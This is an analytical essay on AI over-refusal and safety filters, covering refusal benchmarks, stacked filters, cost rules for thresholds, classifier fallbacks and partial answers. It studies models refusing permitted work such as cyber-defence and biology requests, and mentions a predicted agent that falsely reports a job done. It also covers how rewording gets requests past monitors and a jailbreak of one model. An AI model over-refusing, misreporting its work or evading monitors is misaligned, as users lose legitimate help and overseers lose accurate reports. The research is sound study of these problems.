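| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

XSTest has become too easy to show differences between these models. They still refuse many of the harder prompts, and the two lowest refusal rates on FalseReject are about 15%.

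Opus 5 was the only one of the six models whose provider's classifier blocked a substantial share of prompts. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the classifier accounted for 74% of Opus 5's refusals. If Anthropic retrained the model to be less cautious but left the classifier unchanged, about three quarters of those refusals would remain. Some may be part of a deliberate safety margin, but the benchmark counts them as errors.

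### Are stricter models safer?

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, measuring how often each refused harmless prompts and how often it produced harmful content in response to toxic ones. The paper reports over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, although its appendix lists a few lower rates, down to 0.04%. The correlation between the two kinds of failure was −0.032, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 would be no linear relationship.

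Four of the models, tested on OR-Bench, show how this can happen:

| | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama and DeepSeek differ mostly in how strict they are, while Qwen is much better than Airavata at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones. Differences in strictness push the correlation towards −1 and differences in skill push it towards +1, so the two effects roughly cancel out across the whole sample.

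Airavata alone accounts for much of the cancelling. Without it, the OR-Bench rates in the paper's appendix give a correlation of about −0.38, which would be a moderate trade-off but could still be due to chance with so few models.

Other tests have found that models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the two across 32 models, and in September 2026 *SSP-Bench* reported a similar figure, 0.836. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% for safety on that test but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts. The older Qwen model's good results in the audit may therefore not carry over to its successors.

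Part of the disagreement arises because the tests count different things. OR-Bench rewards a model for refusing harmful prompts, so a model that refuses readily scores high on both safety and over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas count harmful content instead, so a model can pass by answering a hateful question and correcting its premise. Their two judge models' scores also correlated far less for harmful compliance (0.356) than for over-refusal (0.990), and such noise tends to hide a relationship between two measurements.

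Suppose a monitor gives each request a risk score and the filter blocks everything above a threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the filter still blocks everything it blocked before, and usually more. It may therefore miss fewer harmful requests, but it may also block more safe ones. A comparison between different models can't show this effect of making one system stricter. Röttger and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave a small Mistral model safety instructions. The model responded less dangerously to harmful prompts, but it fully refused 9.6% of safe ones, up from 0.8%.

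The audit is good evidence that a high refusal rate doesn't prove a system is safe. But it gives developers no reason to expect that a stricter setting won't refuse more harmless requests. Reducing both wrongful refusals and missed harms requires a better monitor.

### Why systems refuse harmless requests

The crudest cause of over-refusal is what Röttger and colleagues call "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to a trigger word regardless of what the sentence means. In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process on the grounds that it would not help to harm any living being. Recent XSTest scores suggest that leading models now rarely make such obvious mistakes.

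Models may still react to a subject that often comes up in harmful requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from an American student cyber defence competition, in which teams protect live computer systems from professional hackers. The three models tested refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. But these words and users' claims to be authorised were together a poor predictor of individual refusals, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827, so the models were apparently responding to the request's general meaning.

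A defender and an attacker can ask about the same piece of malware in the same words, so a model can only tell them apart by context. In a study by Campbell and colleagues, models refused students more often when their requests mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team. The refusal rate was 21.8% for these requests and 11.6% for the rest. Removing the mention of authorisation lowered the first rate to 13.7%, though rewording alone may explain some of the drop. Attackers also claim to be authorised, so a model that cannot check has good reason to give the claim little weight. Treating the claim as a warning sign goes further, and could make a model more likely to refuse a nursing student who explains why she is asking about a toxin.

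A filter can also err by judging the request without considering how the model would respond. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) tested this in July 2026 on models that accept both images and text. With one model, LLaVA, three input filters blocked 63% to 100% of the requests to which the model's response would have been safe. Some of these blocks made little difference to users, because the paper counts the model's own refusals as safe responses.

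Li and Zhan's most informative test compares two versions of one filter, LoD. The original blocked 62.5% of safe cases and missed 0.3% of unsafe answers. After they retrained it on examples labelled by whether the *answer* was harmful, it blocked 11.2% of safe cases and missed 9.5% of unsafe answers. The retrained version had the advantage of training on data similar to the test data. Li and Zhan's own filter, which predicts from the model's internal activity whether the answer will be harmful, blocked 7.5% of safe cases and missed 5.5% of unsafe ones.

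However, checking the answer isn't enough by itself to prevent over-refusal. Another filter that Li and Zhan tested reads the finished answer and still blocked 65% of the safe cases. On XSTest's safe prompts, which they paired with generated images, their own filter refused 58% with one model and 63% with another. It did better than the alternatives, but not well enough for a product.

Some refusals depend on phrasing that doesn't affect the meaning. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) collected 2,000 borderline prompts and generated five paraphrases of each. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the resulting set. The study compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts the same model had answered, and scored how differently the model had processed them. By this measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were seriously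 inconsistent with its other decisions, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

The score is indirect, since a large difference in processing could also mean that the two prompts were not equivalent. A count of how often a paraphrase changed the outcome would be easier to interpret. Still, the result is a good reason to look beyond the overall refusal rate. A user who gets an inconsistent refusal may get an answer by rewording the request, but learns little about what the system allows.

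### Stacked filters

A system with several filters normally blocks a request if any one of them objects. Suppose three filters each block 2% of harmless requests by mistake, and their errors are independent. The chance that a harmless request passes all three is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.941

so together they block 5.9%. If all three made their mistakes on the same requests, the total would be only 2%, and if they never made the same mistake it would be 6%. A designer who knows only the separate rates therefore cannot say whether a second and third filter will triple the number of false positives or leave it unchanged.

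Even that range assumes that the filters do not affect one another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old model, using 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The model refused 8% of the prompts without any safeguard and between 8% and 39% with one. With all seven, it refused 83%, including 23 prompts that it had not refused with any single safeguard. A designer might have expected 60%, the share that the model refused with at least one of the safeguards used alone.

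Two of the safeguards change what the model generates. One adds cautious instructions, and the other alters copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the replies. Together they can cause refusals that neither would cause alone. On 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the full stack of seven safeguards refused all but two. Few companies would put that many research safeguards around such a weak model, so these rates are weak evidence about commercial products, but they are a strong reason to test filters in the combination that users will encounter.

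### From benchmarks to ordinary traffic

A system that refuses 30% of the prompts in a benchmark may refuse a much smaller share of users' requests. For the hard part of OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues chose prompts that at least three leading models had already refused, which partly explains the high refusal rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their filters to block about 1% of general instructions, and it blocked 26% of the harmless benchmark prompts.

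The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested models on prompts closer to ordinary use. Three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The rate of over-refusal is probably lower, because some of these prompts may have deserved a refusal, even though WildChat's compilers had removed toxic ones from this version. Anthropic's classifiers flag only 0.05% of real traffic, but they are designed to detect a much narrower range of dangers.

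Suppose that 1% of harmless requests are borderline, and that a system refuses 30% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall rate of over-refusal is

0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.4%

A system's overall refusal rate could look excellent in a company's report even if the system refused about 15% of the requests from a security analyst, half of whose requests are borderline.

Benchmarks can differ in which models they rank as over-refusing most, as well as in the rates they measure. *SSP-Bench* found a weak negative correlation between models' scores on XSTest and on its own newer set of prompts. Refusal rates also vary by topic. On average, models refused 16.3% of its harmless prompts about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. A developer could therefore lower the overall measured rate by testing on more of the prompts about illegal activities.

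### Who bears the cost

The best evidence of over-refusal in a particular profession comes from cyber defence. In Campbell and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the students' requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The models most often refused requests about system hardening (closing the gaps an attacker could use), at 43.8%, and malware analysis, at 34.3%. They refused no requests about reading system logs.

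These figures include vague answers as well as outright refusals, and the models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different. The imbalance that Campbell and colleagues describe does not depend on the exact rate. An attacker can pick a model without safeguards, while a defender at a company often has to use one their employer has approved.

Biologists have a similar problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test of language models as biosecurity screeners that had to pick out dangerous sequences from a set containing 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign items. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the benign items and 57 of the toxin stand-ins, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71. Refusing the toxin stand-ins was also a failure, because a screener has to examine dangerous material to identify it. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused nothing, but a laboratory that switched to it would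 be using a less capable model for a job where mistakes matter.

Over-refusal can also make it harder to talk about certain groups of people. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless statements in a set about different groups, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. Al Hasan and Biswas quote a message expressing pride in being Jewish that Llama-3-8B rejected as possibly discriminatory. Models that over-refused this way did not necessarily protect every group well. The highest rate of harmful compliance for any group in the audit was Airavata's 9% on prompts about mental disability.

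Al Hasan and Biswas used only English prompts, so their results cannot show whether speakers of less common languages get more refusals. A monitor trained mostly on English could easily flag harmless phrases in another language, but it could also miss harmful ones. None of these studies measured refusals among doctors or patients.

### What a refusal costs in a long agent task

In a conversation, a mistaken refusal usually costs the user one answer. An agent may carry out a hundred actions for a single task, and each is another chance for a false positive. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode, the chance of at least one mistaken block in 100 actions would be

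1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ = 33%

if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since an agent that is working on something the monitor dislikes may trigger it repeatedly while most other tasks go through untouched.

How much a block harms the user depends on what the agent does next. If the agent finds another route, the user loses a few seconds. Campbell and colleagues worry about a worse outcome, in which an agent responding to a break-in is refused help with one step, leaves the system exposed and reports that the job is done. They did not test agents, so this is a prediction. A person refused the same help would know that the step had failed and could do it by hand.

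A refusal can also affect later steps, because it stays in the text that the agent reads before each new action. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by placing examples of earlier refusals in models' contexts before giving them ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the tasks with no earlier refusals, 5.4% after three examples, and 14.8% after twenty. Llama-3.3-70B's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, but Qwen3-30B-A3B's reached only 0.8%, so the effect varies greatly between models.

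The researchers wrote the twenty refusals into the context instead of letting a filter produce them, and most agents would meet fewer than that in one task. Even so, a filter's false-positive rate may understate how much it disrupts some models' work, because one mistaken block could lead the model to refuse harmless steps that the filter would have allowed. A developer could reduce this risk by removing old refusals from the context once the agent has found another way to do the job.

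## Where to set the threshold

When a filter blocks every request above a certain risk score, the best threshold depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad it is to block a harmless request compared with allowing a harmful one.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would flag 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of flagged requests would be harmless.

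Catching every harmful request would barely raise the share of alarms that are true. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05%, close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's classifiers flag, would leave about 500 false alarms per million requests, and roughly one alarm in six would be true. But if only one request in a million were harmful, only about one alarm in 500 would be true. The actual share of harmful requests is hard to know, because people with bad intentions hide them and operators mostly see the cases that their classifiers flag.

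### The cost rule

A filter can be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false. Let C be the cost of blocking a harmless request and H the harm done by letting a harmful one through. If p is the probability that a particular request is harmful, blocking it costs (1 − p) × C on average and allowing it costs p × H. Blocking is therefore better when

p / (1 − p) > C / H

The left side is the odds of harm. If a missed harm is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the filter should block every request with odds of harm above 1 in 10,000.

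In the example, a flagged request has odds of about 1 in 100 of being harmful, far above that threshold, and an unflagged one has odds of about 1 in a million. If each wrongful block does 1 unit of harm, the classifier's mistakes do about 20,000 units, half from the 9,999 wrongful blocks and half from the one missed request. Having no filter would result in 1,000,000 units of harm.

An operator could also make the classifier's threshold stricter or looser. The table shows the approximate total cost of three invented settings over the same million requests, for three values of H.

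| Setting | Wrongful blocks | Harmful requests missed | Cost if H = 100 | Cost if H = 10,000 | Cost if H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 101,000 | 10,001,000 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 10,100 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 10% | 100,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 200,000 |

Each setting has the lowest total loss for one value of H. If H is 100, having no filter would give a total loss of 10,000, slightly less than the middle setting.

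### Adding a gentler option

Many filters can do something milder than blocking, such as passing the request to a weaker model. Suppose this costs a harmless user c, which is less than C, and removes a share r of the harm from a harmful request. If o is the odds of harm, the average costs (all divided by 1 − p, which doesn't change their order) are:

- Allow: o × H
- Gentle option: c + o × (1 − r) × H
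- Block: C

The gentle option is better than allowing the request when o is above c / (r × H), and better than blocking it when o is below (C − c) / ((1 − r) × H). Some odds satisfy both conditions only if the first limit is lower than the second, which simplifies to

r > c / C

If the gentle option costs users a tenth as much as a block, it has to remove more than a tenth of the harm.

If H = 10,000, C = 1, c = 0.1 and r = 0.8, the gentle option is best for odds between 1 in 80,000 and about 1 in 2,200. At odds of 1 in 5,000, for example, the loss is 2 units from allowing the request, 1 from blocking it, and 0.5 from the gentle option. If r is only 0.1, both limits are 1 in 10,000, which leaves no range where the gentle option is best, so the filter should allow requests below those odds and block requests above them.

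A gentle option should also make a filter act more often. With blocking alone, the filter in this example would ignore a request with odds of 1 in 50,000, but with the gentle option it should intervene. The smooth filter in the racing experiment similarly made smaller corrections, but for more of the time.

### How much depends on H

Estimates of H can reasonably differ by a factor of thousands. Suppose a wrongful block wastes five minutes of a user's time, worth $2, and a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage. H then depends on the chance that one missed request leads to such an attack:

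| Chance that a missed request leads to an attack | H | Block when odds exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | 1 in 5 million |

A filter using the last of these thresholds might have to block almost every question about infectious disease. Such attacks are too rare for anyone to estimate the chance from experience, so choosing a threshold relies heavily on judgement.

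However, H does not appear in the condition r > c / C, so an operator with no idea how large H is can still work out whether a gentle option is worth building. The operator needs H only to decide when to use that option. In the earlier example, multiplying H by 100 moves the gentle band to odds between 1 in 8 million and about 1 in 220,000.

The harm from one missed request also depends on how well the filter stops the others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) models a dangerous scientific process as a series of steps, each needing its own answer. It assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the results of the most successful person who tested the filter. If the process has ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so a single missed request may be of little use to the attacker. But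 the model treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, and an attacker who finds one method that works on every step would get all ten answers.

### What developers' settings imply

Developers who never state a value for H still imply one when they set a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe monitors that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, so it costs very little to run. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise

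50 × (share of ordinary prompts flagged) + 5 × (share of attacks missed)

By this formula, flagging 1% of ordinary prompts is as bad as missing 10% of attacks. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, then about 10,000 wrongful flags per million requests are as bad as 10 missed attacks, so H is about 1,000 times C. If 1 request in a million is an attack, the same weights imply that H is about 100,000 times C.

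Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of only 2 when they scored the finished monitors, because they considered it acceptable to flag these questions occasionally. This may be fairer to security professionals than it seems, because the weights apply to error rates, so a rarer kind of request should have a lower weight even if each mistake does the same harm. If harmless security questions make up less than about 4% of traffic, each wrongful flag on one of them counts for more than a wrongful flag on an ordinary prompt.

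Sharma and colleagues instead limited false positives. They looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on real multi-turn conversations, with looser limits on two other sets of prompts. This avoids estimating H but doesn't account for the base rate. If attacks became ten times as common, the cost rule would lower the threshold, while a limit on false positives would leave it unchanged.

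### The price of Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on thousands of harmless and harmful examples, which a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and forbidden. The prototype was extremely hard to break but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version covering the same dangers refused about 1.74%. Fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded against it, although nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new version.

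A narrower version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Unlike a wrongful block, the extra computation affects every conversation, including those of people who never ask about chemistry.

The 2026 successor reduced the computing cost far more than the refusal rate. Its 0.05% flag rate looks like a huge improvement on 0.38%, but those figures come from different tests. Cunningham and colleagues also compared it with their own version of the older design and two intermediate ones:

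| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

In this comparison, refusals fell by about a third and the computation used for filtering fell by more than 96%. If the older design added about 24% to the computation needed to run a model, the final system would add less than 1%. The differences in the last column are less certain, because testers found only one serious weakness in the final system and two in the single classifier.

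Most of the saving comes from using two stages with different thresholds. A probe that needs little computation reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier that needs more. The system then combines the two scores and blocks about 0.05% of all exchanges. Under the cost rule, the probe's threshold should be very low, because a false alarm at the first stage uses only a little computing time and C is therefore tiny.

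### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic chose a much more cautious setting for Fable 5, released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company made the safety margin for cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch. The classifiers also covered biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The system openly passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The exception was a hidden limit on help with AI development, which Anthropic soon made visible.

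According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The 0.05% figure for Constitutional Classifiers is a share of single exchanges, so the two rates are not directly comparable. If a typical session had 20 exchanges and the flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges. That is still about five times the rate for Constitutional Classifiers, but Fable 5's classifiers covered many more subjects.

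Some of the blocks were plainly mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, just after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 can answer that question well, so the switch removed no harm. That means r was zero, and no value of H could justify the switch. Fable 5 answered the question normally by the next day or so.

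For advanced hacking, the same fallback removes much more of the harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, says the classifiers fired so consistently in tests of offensive skills that its performance with fallback was nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. If H counts only the harm Fable could do beyond what Opus 4.8 could, r is close to 1 for the requests the classifiers catch. Refusing instead would prevent almost no further harm, because anyone refused could take the request to Opus 4.8 directly.

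How much a wrongful fallback harms a user depends on what the user would otherwise have had. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the practical alternative to using Opus 5% of the time was using it 100% of the time, because Anthropic would not have released the model without strong safeguards. By this reasoning, a biologist whose questions went to Opus was no worse off than the day before the launch. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 with a broad filter, but a weaker one for keeping the filter broad. Once a more precise classifier is possible, each unnecessary fallback gives the user a worse answer than Fable 5 would have given. Mowshowitz wants the fallback rate to fall to 1% and then 0.1%.

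The margin also protects against attackers who reword a request to make it look safer. The cost rule doesn't account for this because it treats the odds of harm as fixed. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and a dangerous one normally scores 80. A disguise that lowers the score by 15 points would get it past a threshold of 70 but not one of 40. Anthropic argues that most ways of tricking its classifiers will therefore let through only requests in the margin, which are probably harmless.

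This argument was tested within days, when Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. When Anthropic ran its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had only entered the safety margin.

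It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's account is right, a missed request of this kind added little to what attackers could already do, so the cost rule gives only a weak reason to block it. But the company also had to satisfy a government that could restrict the model, and more false alarms for programmers were probably better than no access to Fable 5 at all.

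### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. Four of the monitors that Kramár and colleagues tested show the difference:

| Monitor | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short, undisguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
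| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% |
| Simple probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% |
| Probe designed with AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% |

Using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Flash has much the same effect as raising the threshold, since it reduces false alarms but nearly doubles the misses. The probe designed with AlphaEvolve, Google's system for inventing algorithms, beats the simple probe in all three columns. However, it did worse on very long harmless prompts, flagging 1.7% of them compared with the simple probe's 0.5%.

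Combining monitors can also help. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. They also report a combination that outperformed Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error estimates overlap considerably, so these rankings are uncertain.

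A developer can also change the rules for what the filter should block. If the new rules allow questions about lab results, the filter will interrupt fewer people even if the classifier is no more accurate and its threshold stays the same. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it reduced Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic attributes the drop to the classifier getting better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. That is plausible, but a higher threshold could also have caused it. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it doesn't give the miss rates before and after the change, which would show which explanation is right.

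When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was better at hacking, yet it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A better classifier could achieve both. But Anthropic defines false positives here as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which may exclude harmless requests that it deliberately blocks as part of the margin. It also changed the rules so that Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where such searches are more often preparation for an attack. The filter still triggers more often than the one on Opus 5.

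Rules like these let an operator use different thresholds for different dangers. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups (prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign) and decides for each group whether to allow, monitor or block the requests. This fits the cost rule better than a single threshold, because H is much larger for an attack on a power grid than for a question about passwords.

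### What a monitor adds to the model's own refusals

The cost rule so far has assumed that the model would answer any request the filter lets through. Many models would refuse some of the harmful ones anyway, so blocking those prevents no harm. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore measured how many harmful requests monitors catch among those the model would answer.

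Karne took 647 harmful requests and wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all with the same aim. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight tries, but only 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. Seven monitors then checked the same requests, with thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. All seven caught fewer of the requests that the model answered than of those it refused.

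The monitor Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the indirect requests that the model refused and 4% of those the model answered. Only about 14 of its roughly 94 catches could have prevented an answer. The best monitor on indirect requests, gpt-oss-safeguard, caught 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones, so about half its catches could have prevented an answer. Karne traces the problem to the model and the monitors both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm.

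Lowering the threshold was a poor remedy for missed requests. Karne looked at 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. Even when the four monitors that read the text were allowed to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, they missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average. Using two monitors together barely helped, because they tended to miss the same requests.

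Retraining worked much better. Karne trained another monitor, Qwen3Guard, on all three versions of harmful requests. Its catch rate on indirect requests that the model answered rose from 24% to 98%, with the false-positive rate still set at 1% on ordinary prompts. But it had learned to associate indirect wording with harm, and now flagged 16% of harmless requests phrased that way. Adding harmless requests in all three styles to the training data reduced this to about 1%, while the monitor still caught 89% of the harmful ones. It also began to flag 9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 0.4%, because it had come to associate words like "kill" with harm.

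Karne tried to reduce these false alarms by training the monitor on 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that look dangerous. False alarms on XSTest fell by only about one percentage point, while the average catch rate on 24 unfamiliar sets of harmful requests dropped from 55% to 44%, the same as before any retraining. Many OR-Bench prompts are indirect and close to a harmful subject, so the monitor seems to have learned that such phrasing is safe. A developer who trains a filter on an over-refusal benchmark could therefore make it less annoying but worse at catching harmful requests.

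Anthropic's classifiers appear to add much more protection than the monitors in Karne's study. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that 86% of attempts to trick the model succeeded without the first classifiers and 4.4% with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model's own training had missed. These classifiers had a narrower task, and their training included many disguised requests. They also checked the model's answers, while Karne's monitors checked only the request. Karne's results may not predict how a commercial filter would perform, because the tests used single requests in English and the retraining results rest on just 105 requests that the model answered. A developer can test its own monitor fairly easily by collecting the harmful requests that its model answers and counting how many the monitor catches.

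## Between a full answer and a refusal

A response milder than a block is worth using if it prevents enough harm to justify the trouble it causes harmless users. A chatbot can give part of an answer, a filter can steer the text while the model is writing it, and a filter on an agent can replace a dangerous action with a safe one. Any of these can still let some harm through or spoil an answer or action that was fine.

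### How people react to partial answers

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared partial answers with four other kinds of reply. The study recruited 480 people in the United States, who made 3,840 ratings. Each person read eight requests to a chatbot, along with an assigned motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a book or a person seeking jokes to use against a particular group. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. They either refused flatly, refused with a reason, declined but offered something related, answered in part, or answered in full.

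People rated full answers highest. Partial answers lowered ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. The motive people were assigned had little effect overall. Even those assigned a malicious one preferred full answers, so user ratings are a poor guide to which requests a chatbot should answer.

If these ratings captured everything a harmless user loses, the loss from a partial answer would be less than half the loss from a refusal. By the condition r > c / C, a partial answer would then be worth using for some requests if it removed half of the harm. The real loss is probably larger, because the participants did not need the information. A parent whose child has eaten a berry needs to know how much is dangerous, and a partial answer about a plant toxin leaves that out. The study also cannot show how much harm a partial answer removes,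 because the researchers had screened every reply for harmful content.

The partial answers in the study were "deliberately vague" and did not indicate that anything was missing. Whether or not that is honest, it can waste a user's time, because someone who thinks an answer is complete has no reason to look elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models seldom gave partial answers. One reason may be the reward models that developers use in training, which score replies so that the language model learns to produce high-scoring ones. Among replies that stopped short of a full answer, the six reward models they tested often scored partial answers lowest, and several favored a flat refusal when the motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues criticize the reward models for failing to reflect what users want. That is fair for ambiguous requests, but favoring a clear refusal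 isn't obviously wrong when someone has stated a bad motive.

### Safe-completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described how it had trained GPT-5 to give partial answers, using a method it calls safe-completions. The method changes the model itself, so it is not a runtime filter, and OpenAI uses it alongside separate content filters. During training, one reward model scores an answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The language model then receives

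reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a full answer with dangerous details scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a partial answer scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair of scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the partial answer. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would get a reward of 1, almost as much as the refusal's 1.1.

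Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores can still favor an answer with slightly too much detail over a safe partial answer. The more detailed answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, for a product of 0.7, which is higher than the safe answer's. OpenAI gives severe violations a safety score of 0, so only minor violations can outscore a safe partial answer.

OpenAI's main example is a request for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a firework from a distance. Its earlier model o3, which had learned only to comply or refuse, gave full specifications for one wording of the request and refused a blunter one for the same figures. GPT-5 withheld the figures, recommended professional standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers. A licensed technician could use GPT-5's answer, though it would take longer than reading the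 figures in o3's.

The cleanest test compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. OpenAI ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had another model grade the answers. The version trained on safe-completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of its safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of this rise could come from replacing flat refusals, which score 1, with general safety advice, which scores 2, so it may be less worrying than it sounds.

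Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

In one category, malicious requests about illegal activities, the new version was slightly less safe. OpenAI argues that the extra failures were probably less harmful. Some extra failures are to be expected, because a model that tries to give a useful answer has more chances to reveal too much than one that refuses. In OpenAI's comparison on biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so safe-completions may explain only part of the improvement.

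OpenAI graded each answer separately, so its results don't show how much someone could learn by asking ten narrow questions and combining the partial answers.

### Partial answers and output filters

A partial answer is hard for an output filter to judge because it discusses a dangerous subject but leaves out the most dangerous details. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, explain why such answers cause more errors. Suppose a monitor correctly estimates the probability that each answer is harmful, and the filter blocks everything at 50% or above. The filter will show users answers rated 49%, about half of which are harmful, and block answers rated 51%, about half of which are harmless. At 2% or 98%, it is nearly always right.

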